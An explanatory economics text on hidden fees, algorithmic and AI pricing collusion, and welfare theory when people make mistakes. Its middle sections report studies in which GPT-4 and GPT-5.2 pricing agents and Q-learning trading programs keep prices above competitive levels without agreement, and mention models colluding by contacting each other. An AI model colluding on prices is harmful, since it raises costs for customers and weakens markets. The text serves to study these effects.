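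Advisers can sometimes profit by informing guests when a hotel cannot. An unwary guest at the $80 hotel would save $10 by learning about the extras, and might pay an adviser part of that. But someone who never thinks about extras has no reason to buy advice about them. Advisers also have their own interests. Gabaix and Laibson note that personal finance magazines tend to recommend that readers actively manage their investments, which gives them a reason to keep buying the magazine.

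Outside scrutiny sometimes changes a firm's behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that the delivery company Instacart ended a programme that showed some customers different prices for the same item. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports had found that Instacart offered nearly 75% of its grocery items at more than one price.

The ticket website StubHub tested more directly whether honest pricing was profitable. It had been including fees in the prices it first showed customers, but in 2015 it showed some of them the fees only at checkout. Tom Blake and colleagues reported in 2021 that the customers who saw the fees late spent about 21% more. After the test, StubHub moved the fees to checkout for everyone.

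### When disclosure and price limits help

If firms gain by hiding prices, a government can make them disclose those prices. This is easiest when one number captures most of the cost, such as the price of ink per page. It is harder for a bank, which has fees for thousands of services that no single number sums up. Since May 2025, a federal rule has required American hotels and ticket sellers to include compulsory fees in the prices they advertise. Optional extras like those in Gabaix and Laibson's example can still surprise customers.

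A 2009 US credit card law both limited fees and required new disclosures, so the two approaches can be compared. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2015 that the limits reduced borrowing costs by 1.6% of the average balance, or about $11.9 billion, a year. The law also made banks show how much a customer would have to pay each month to clear the debt in three years. Slightly more people paid that amount, but total repayments did not change noticeably.

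In a perfectly competitive market, banks would have raised other charges to make up for the lost fees, just as the $80 hotel would have to charge $100 if it could not charge for extras. The researchers found no such increase, which suggests that competition among card issuers had been weak. Where competition is strong, a limit on hidden fees may mainly end the subsidy from unwary customers to informed ones. Gabaix and Laibson thought price limits often did more harm than good.

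### Programs that learn not to undercut

Competition can also fail when customers make no mistakes. Firms that agree to keep prices high form a cartel, which is usually illegal. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) recounts that researchers began asking around 2015 whether pricing programs could reach similarly high prices without an agreement.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that they could, at least in simulations. Two firms sold similar products that cost $1 each to make, and a program set each firm's price. If each firm chose its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about $1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92. The table shows profits per period in a scaled-up version of this market.

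| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

If both firms charge $1.92, A can gain about $7 by cutting its price to $1.66 for one period. But if B responds with a price war that takes both prices down to $1.47, A earns about $12 less than before in each period of the war. The threat of a price war can therefore keep both prices high. The high prices reduce allocative efficiency from about 99% to 85% because some customers stop buying.

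Calvano's programs used a method called Q-learning. Each program kept a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous period. After each period, it updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next period).

Here w is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on the future. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, which it did less and less often. It had no model of its customers or its rival.

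The programs' profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the non-collusive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and both prices then gradually returned to the old level. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, and a clever rival could exploit them. Many economists doubted that firms would use such programs in practice.

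### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models can set prices without this long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could not message each other.

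The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices rose well above $1.47 with both, but they were higher with the first set, and profits came close to the monopoly level. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with the first set and the newer GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79, and the average profit was $27.

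To find out why, they searched the GPT-4 agents' plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then returned to early periods of the same runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised its price by about 4 cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The plans therefore influenced prices, though 4 cents is a small part of the gap between $1.47 and the prices the agents charged.

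Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to follow each other's price changes, which the researchers interpret as a system of rewards and punishments. The punishments look mild. With the first set of instructions, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other typically cut its own by only about 1 cent in the next period.

If B responded that mildly in the market above, A could permanently cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66, and B's price would eventually fall by only about 5 cents. A would then earn about $39 per period instead of $34. The agents may have been giving up profit because they overestimated the risk of price wars, unless their rivals would have reacted more strongly to a large cut. When the researchers paired two agents that had different instructions, the one with the second set charged less and earned more.

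Real agents may also be able to communicate. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded by contacting each other.

### Two routes to high trading profits

When informed traders in financial markets buy heavily on good news, the price rises quickly and their profit shrinks. They earn more in total if they all trade cautiously, but each could earn even more by trading aggressively while the others hold back.

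Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such traders with Q-learning programs. The programs were given an asset's value and traded it alongside people who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to its value. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing. They did this in two ways, depending on the market.

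When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, prices revealed whether someone had traded aggressively. The programs learned to trade cautiously as long as prices moved moderately and aggressively after a large move, a strategy that works like the threat of a price war.

When there was a lot of random trading, prices no longer showed who had done what, so the threat could not work. The programs still traded cautiously, but because of an error in how they learned. Suppose aggressive trading is equally likely to earn $30 or lose $10, while cautious trading always earns $8. A program correctly values aggressive trading at its average of $10 and gives each new result a weight of 20% when it updates that estimate.

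- After a loss, its estimate falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = $6. It switches to cautious trading and rarely tries the alternative again, so it does not discover its mistake.
- After a gain, its estimate rises to $14. It continues to trade aggressively, and later results correct the estimate.

One program that makes this error loses $2 per trade on average. But if all the programs make it, prices move less against them and they all earn more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishment strategy. In both cases, prices contained less information and were further from the asset's value, and trading cost other people more. Arbitrage is weaker in such a market because the traders who know the asset's value do too little to move the price toward it.

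A similar error can raise prices in shops. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers who estimate demand with a wrong model and then choose the best price according to that model. In the market with firms A and B, if both raise their prices from $1.47 to $1.57, each sells about one unit less. If only one does, it sells about ten fewer. If both prices happen to rise together, a program that ignores its rival may estimate that a higher price loses few sales, and raise its price again.

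Besides holding back, programs that plan ahead may create bubbles. Goldstein (2026) described newer simulations in which they learned to do this by trading aggressively together, and then learned to sell together.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. This is a fair point about the word, and it matters legally because competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent. But a customer who overpays loses the same amount whether or not the sellers agreed on the price.

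### What high prices can prove

An agent may charge more than the competitive price without colluding, because it is bad at setting prices. Struski and colleagues warn that a high price is a sign of collusion only if agents that do not collude would reach the competitive price, and their own agents failed to do so reliably in a double auction.

Fish and colleagues partly answer this by testing GPT-4 as a firm with no competitor. It found the most profitable price in every run, so it could solve the easier problem, but this does not show that it would find $1.47 when it had a rival. A more direct test would pair it with a program that always charges $1.47 and never retaliates. If GPT-4 still charged $1.79, it would be making a mistake, because lowering its price could not start a price war.

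Comparing markets in field data can rule out some explanations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. In a 2020 version of the study, profit margins rose by 28% in areas with two stations when both adopted the software. Margins did not rise when only one did, or at stations without local competitors. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

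If the software overcharged everywhere, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitor or whose competitor had not adopted it. The study is therefore good evidence that the software weakened competition. It cannot show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or shared the same error, because both would raise margins most where all stations used the software.

Pricing software can also coordinate competitors' prices directly. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied American landlords who used the same software to set rents, and estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an apartment. Because the software drew on data from competing landlords, it could coordinate their rents without separate programs having to learn about each other.

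## Which welfare claims survive when people make mistakes

Buyers can make mistakes even if no seller hides a charge and no pricing program keeps a price high. The first welfare theorem then doesn't apply, because its proof assumes that people choose the best bundle they can afford. Some economists have looked for weaker claims about efficiency that hold however badly people choose. Others have proposed different standards for judging a market.

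### One mistake is enough

Nora has 12 apples and Omar has 12 pears. Each person's satisfaction is the number of apples they end up with multiplied by the number of pears, so both prefer a mix. If both choose well, one apple trades for one pear, and each ends up with six of each fruit.

Now suppose Omar spends three quarters of his income on apples, a habit from when his children lived at home and ate them. At the old price he wants nine apples, but Nora will sell only six, so the price rises to 1.5 pears. The market clears at that price, with Nora selling six apples for nine pears. The table gives satisfaction in brackets.

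| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose well | 6 apples, 6 pears (36) | 6 apples, 6 pears (36) |
| Omar chooses badly | 6 apples, 9 pears (54) | 6 apples, 3 pears (18) |
| Omar then swaps an apple for a pear | 7 apples, 8 pears (56) | 5 apples, 4 pears (20) |

The swap would make both of them better off, so the equilibrium is not Pareto efficient. Omar does not propose it, because he thinks he already has the right mixture. The theorem's proof fails at its first step, which is that anything Omar likes better must have been too expensive for him. Five apples and four pears would have cost the equivalent of 11.5 pears, and he had 12 to spend.

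Mandler (2013) notes in *Irrationality-proofness* that a single person's mistakes can make a competitive equilibrium inefficient. The loss may still be tiny, since one careless shopper among a million wastes very little.

### What rational people can count on

Mandler looked for properties of markets that survive when irrational people join. His main result for consumers is that the rational people in a market cannot leave and divide the goods they own among themselves so that some of them are better off than in the market and none is worse off. This holds however many other people choose badly.

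Suppose Paul, who is rational and also has 12 pears, joins Nora and Omar. Apples are now scarcer relative to pears, so each costs 2 pears if everyone chooses well and 2.5 if Omar follows his habit.

| Satisfaction | Nora | Paul | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses well | 72 | 18 | 18 |
| Omar chooses badly | 90 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Nora and Paul leave and share equally | 36 | 36 | – |

Omar's habit also hurts Paul by raising the price of the apples he wants. Paul would gladly leave with Nora and split their fruit, but she would refuse. To match the 90 she gets in the market, he would have to keep only about 2.5 of each fruit, which would give him 6.3 instead of 14.4.

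The proof applies the reasoning behind the first welfare theorem to the rational people alone. If they could gain by leaving, their new bundles would together be worth more at market prices than everything they own. But they would have only what they own to share out, so this is impossible.

The sum does not include Omar, so his mistakes cannot affect the conclusion. Mandler adapted the argument from Lloyd Shapley's proof that competitive allocations lie in the "core", the set of allocations that no group of people could improve on by leaving.

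Mandler also showed that rational people usually gain from trading with irrational ones. If the two groups trade with each other and the rational people prefer mixtures to extremes, then leaving to trade only among themselves would make at least one rational person worse off. If leaving instead kept them all exactly as satisfied as they are now, the proof above would be contradicted, because giving each of them a bundle halfway between their old and new ones would make at least one of them better off and none worse off, without costing more in total than the goods they own.

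This guarantee is much weaker than Pareto efficiency. It offers Omar nothing, and it does not protect Paul from the effects of Omar's habit. It also does not rule out that rational people could do better by acting together to change prices.

### Why production can stay efficient

The results for firms are stronger. Suppose rational firms can make any number of chairs for $40 each. Competition among them keeps the price at $40, so a firm that spends $50 on each chair loses $10 per chair and goes bankrupt. An irrational firm can survive only if it also makes chairs for $40. Mandler proved that production is then fully efficient, meaning that the economy could not make more of one good with the same resources without making less of another.

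His result requires the rational firms to have technology at least as good as that of the irrational ones. If an irrational firm were the only one able to make chairs for $25 each, it could carelessly spend $35 on each and still make a profit.

It also requires constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Suppose a farmer with unusually fertile land can grow wheat for $3 a bushel and sell it for $5. He can waste up to $2 a bushel without going bankrupt, and rivals cannot copy him because they lack the land. If he had to rent the land, rational farmers would bid up the rent until he had no profit left to waste. Mandler considers constant returns plausible in the long run, when firms can buy or rent everything they need, but not in the short run.

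The proof uses both conditions. If production were wasteful, some other set of plans would earn more in total at the same prices. The rational firms are already maximising their profits, so the extra profit must come from better plans for the irrational firms. But the rational firms could copy those plans on any scale, so their profits would have no limit and they could not have been maximising them.

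Here, rational firms drive out wasteful ones by keeping prices low, whereas in most theories of market selection, efficient firms take over by growing faster. Consumers like Omar face no similar pressure to leave the market.

The difference matters for economic reforms. Economists often recommend paying the losers a fixed sum so that a reform harms nobody. Suppose a government ends a tariff that protected the firm with the $50 chairs, and gives the firm $1 million in compensation. A rational owner would close the factory and keep the money. An irrational one might keep making chairs at a loss of $10 each until the money ran out, which would take 100,000 chairs. Without compensation, the waste ends but the owner is worse off. Mandler concludes that in such cases a government must choose between efficient production and a reform that harms nobody. He applies this to the European Union's replacement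 of crop subsidies with fixed payments, and to free carbon permits for firms.

### Markets and designed games

Goods can be allocated without relying on prices. Economists have designed games in which people announce what they want and fixed rules determine what they get. If all the players are rational, some of these games lead to the same allocations as a competitive market. Mandler compared how well these games and markets work when people are irrational.

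In one of his examples, each player announces a list of prices and a bundle that she could afford at those prices. If everyone announces the same prices and the bundles add up to the available goods, each player gets the bundle she announced. If one player announces higher prices than the rest, she can have any available bundle that she could afford at the others' prices, and they get nothing. If the players announce three or more different lists, the player who announced the highest prices gets everything. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

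When everyone is rational, they can settle on the competitive prices, because a player who deviates gets only what she could have had anyway. Suppose instead that one irrational player asks for an arbitrary bundle, so that the requests no longer match the total supply. A rational player will then announce higher prices to avoid getting nothing, and another will try to beat her by announcing even higher ones. Since there is no highest price, the game has no equilibrium.

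Mandler also designed a game that works better when some players are irrational. Its rules let the rational players form a bloc that outbids everyone else and shares out its own goods. They do at least as well as they could by leaving, but they typically lose the gains from trading with irrational people. They also have to know how the irrational players will act, while in a market they need only know the prices. This is a limited point in favour of markets, because the alternatives are theoretical constructions that nobody uses to share out goods.

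### Judging markets by what they offer

Mandler assumes that irrational people have consistent preferences but fail to act on them. If Omar wants apples in the morning and pears in the evening, it may be unclear which is better for him. In *The opportunity criterion*, Robert Sugden (2004) proposed a way to judge markets without answering that question. He argued that opportunity and responsibility have moral value, and judged an economy by the trades it makes available, not by how well people's choices satisfy their preferences.

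Sugden later refined the criterion with McQuillin. A market satisfies the refined version if people's choices are compatible with the available goods and the market has not denied them any other feasible set of trades that they might all reasonably want. A trade does not count as one a person might want if she could already get the same goods and keep more money. The only judgment about people's wants that the criterion requires is that more money is better than less.

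In the two-person example, pears can serve as money. After trading in the market, Nora and Omar had still not made a swap that would have helped them both. That swap would have left Omar with five apples and four pears, but at the market price he could already have bought five apples and kept 4.5 pears. The market therefore satisfies the criterion, although the allocation is not Pareto efficient.

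This is true of every market that clears at a single set of prices, as Sugden proves in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (2016). However the goods are rearranged, people's net gains, valued at market prices, add up to zero, because whatever one person gains, another gives up. Either everyone breaks even, in which case they could all have made these trades at market prices, or someone gives up more than she gets, in which case she could have bought the same goods on the market and kept the difference. The argument doesn't depend on people's preferences, so it holds even if they choose inconsistently.

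The same paper contains a stronger version, in which the market must not deny any group a trade its members could make among themselves. Markets with a single set of prices also pass this test, and in very large economies almost no other arrangements do. Suppose Omar can only buy apples at two pears each and sell them at one, while Nora can only buy at one and sell at two. With just these two people, the arrangement can pass. But if a second person has Omar's terms, the two of them could trade with each other at 1.5 pears per apple, and the arrangement prevents this.

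Someone still has to find the prices, and in the 2004 model rational traders from outside the economy do this by competing to profit from irrational consumers. Their arbitrage makes different prices for the same good converge. Sugden concluded that competition makes money pumps benign overall, even for people with incoherent preferences. If Omar will buy apples every morning and sell them back for less every evening, a lone trader can drain his savings, but competing traders will offer him better terms.

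Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, gives entrepreneurs a similar role. They try to anticipate what people will want when the time comes, not what they plan to want. Sugden's theory therefore requires much less of consumers than the first welfare theorem does, but, as Kirzner said of Becker's theory, it relies on somebody noticing opportunities for profit. It also requires consumers' overall behaviour to be predictable enough for prices to clear the market.

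### Is a wasted opportunity worth having?

The market for the useless tonic also satisfies Sugden's criterion, because nobody had to buy it. Critics can reasonably object that an opportunity is worth little to someone who will predictably misuse it. People may also want to restrict their own future choices. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) argues that Sugden's "responsible person", who rejects any such restriction, is not a convincing role model.

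Sugden compares opportunity to a pension. A 30-year-old choosing a pension plan has good reason to want a larger pension, even though she doesn't know whether she will spend it on a world cruise, care for dementia or a home for stray dogs. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a defence of his 2018 book, Sugden says he is advising citizens about what is in their interest, much as a financial adviser would. He does not claim that opportunity is what ultimately matters, and leaves citizens to decide what matters in their own lives.

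The analogy works well for someone who does not know what she will want, but less well for someone who can foresee a specific mistake. For example, someone who expects to be an easy target for fraud at 80 may sensibly prefer a monthly income to a lump sum, even though the lump sum gives her more options.

Sugden partly accepts this. He discusses a small German town where a new hypermarket opens. Residents might wish they could stay away but find its low prices and wide choice too tempting. He concedes that his book said little about such cases and was perhaps too casual in doubting that people often recognise their own lack of self-control. An earlier paper with McQuillin, *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*, treated a person whose preferences change over time as a series of selves who trade with one another. It found that competitive markets give these selves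 as much opportunity as possible. But this includes opportunities for the self who gives in to temptation, which some residents would like to prevent.

Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, in *Taking psychology seriously*, call the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because people also value feeling competent and in control. Sugden replies that people can use their opportunities to pursue these feelings, for example by taking an interesting job instead of a better-paid one.

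Another objection is that rational people may gain at others' expense. Omar's mistake raised Nora's satisfaction from 36 to 54 and halved his own. Sugden acknowledges that his criterion does not account for distribution, and even argues that "markets cannot be fair". People can have many options only if each accepts that some of their own may disappear when others use theirs. If two countries remove a barrier to trade, for instance, people gain the chance to trade across the border, but some will face worse prices.

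This is a good answer to Paul, who loses because someone else wants apples, but a weaker one to the hotel guest whose bill subsidises better-informed guests. She loses because sellers designed their prices around her inattention, and the extra options helped only people who noticed them.

### Keeping choice as the guide

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to preserve the usual link between choice and welfare without assuming that people choose consistently. Roughly, they treat one option as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of a list, they make no judgment.

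In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a man takes strawberry jam when the shop has only one other flavour but leaves with nothing when it has thirty. One could argue that leaving with nothing is best for him, since he chose it from the full range, or that strawberry jam is best, since he chose it when the decision was easier. His choices alone do not show which is right, so Bernheim and Rangel accept both answers.

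If every choice counts, competitive equilibria are efficient by this standard under almost any pattern of consumer behaviour, as long as firms maximise profit. If a person could have afforded something but chose something else, it does not count as better than what she chose. Anything better must therefore have been too expensive for her, and the rest of the usual proof of the first welfare theorem applies.

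But the result holds only because the standard is lenient. Omar chose six apples and three pears over five apples and 4.5 pears, and that single choice is enough to rule out calling the second bundle better for him. When people contradict themselves more, more allocations count as efficient, so we learn less from calling an allocation efficient.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an economist to exclude some choices. They call a choice a mistake if the person misunderstands her options when she makes it and it contradicts the choices she makes when she understands them. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know the traffic comes from the right. The visitors do not want to be hit by a car, so their choice is a poor guide to their welfare.

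An economist needs evidence about attention, memory or knowledge to identify such mistakes. Suppose Omar buys so many apples because he has not noticed that their price has risen, but prefers five apples and four pears to six apples and three pears whenever he knows the price. The economist can then discard the uninformed choice and call the equilibrium inefficient. Bernheim and Rangel describe this as a new class of potential market failure.

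For some people, such as young children or those with dementia, nearly all choices may be suspect. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that one could instead use the choices of similar people who do understand their options. They acknowledge that this allows for paternalism.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler want policies to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They have in mind the choices people would make with full information, attention and self-control. Some behavioural economists argue that some paternalism is unavoidable, because when a person's preferences conflict, somebody has to decide which ones count. Sugden (2008), in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, replies that markets work by mutual advantage, so they do not need anyone to make that decision.

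Sugden also doubts that a consistent set of preferences lies beneath people's errors. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticised behavioural economists for assuming one. On their account, these economists picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Sugden says nobody has explained how this inner agent is supposed to reason. If a man's choice between cake and fruit depends on which comes first on the counter, his view of how much his health matters may depend on equally trivial things.

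Bernheim and Rangel's approach is less open to this criticism, because it leaves conflicts between preferences unresolved and corrects only misunderstandings. Sugden accepts one of Bernheim's examples, in which a woman picks a box of pears because she misremembers what is in it. He objects to another, an experiment in which Bernheim and colleagues asked people to value the same investment twice, once described by its final payment and once by its rate of return. If someone gave different values and did not understand compound interest, the researchers treated the value based on the final payment as correct.

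Suppose an investment of $100 grows by 7% a year for 20 years, to $387. A woman values it at $150 when she learns the final amount and at $110 when she learns the growth rate. Sugden argues that the two descriptions are like two languages, and that neither is more correct than the other. He considers it elitist to infer that people make mistakes in everyday decisions because they do not know the mathematics economists use.

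But if she thinks that 7% a year for 20 years produces $240, she is wrong about what she would receive. If we tell her the correct figure and she then values both descriptions at $150, it is fair to call her first answer a mistake. If she still values them differently, she is no longer making a factual error, and Sugden's objection is much stronger.

Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and sets out limitations of the opportunity criterion. One is that an economy either satisfies the criterion or does not, so it cannot rank two economies that both fail. Sugden accepted this and sketched a way to compare such economies by the range of trades open to each group. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's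 criticism, which leaves less reason to adopt Sugden's more radical alternative.

The two sides agree on more policies than one might expect. Sugden thinks most people would admit they do not read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably want a regulator to make the important clauses stand out. But he objects to requiring carmakers to meet average fuel-efficiency standards, which Sunstein supports on the grounds that buyers give too little attention to running costs even when a label shows them. Sugden thinks this policy cannot rest on buyers' agreement unless they themselves believe they are neglecting those costs. Bernheim and Rangel's approach would let an economist call the purchase a mistake without the buyer's agreement, but only with evidence that the buyer overlooked the running costs and chooses differently when she takes them into account.
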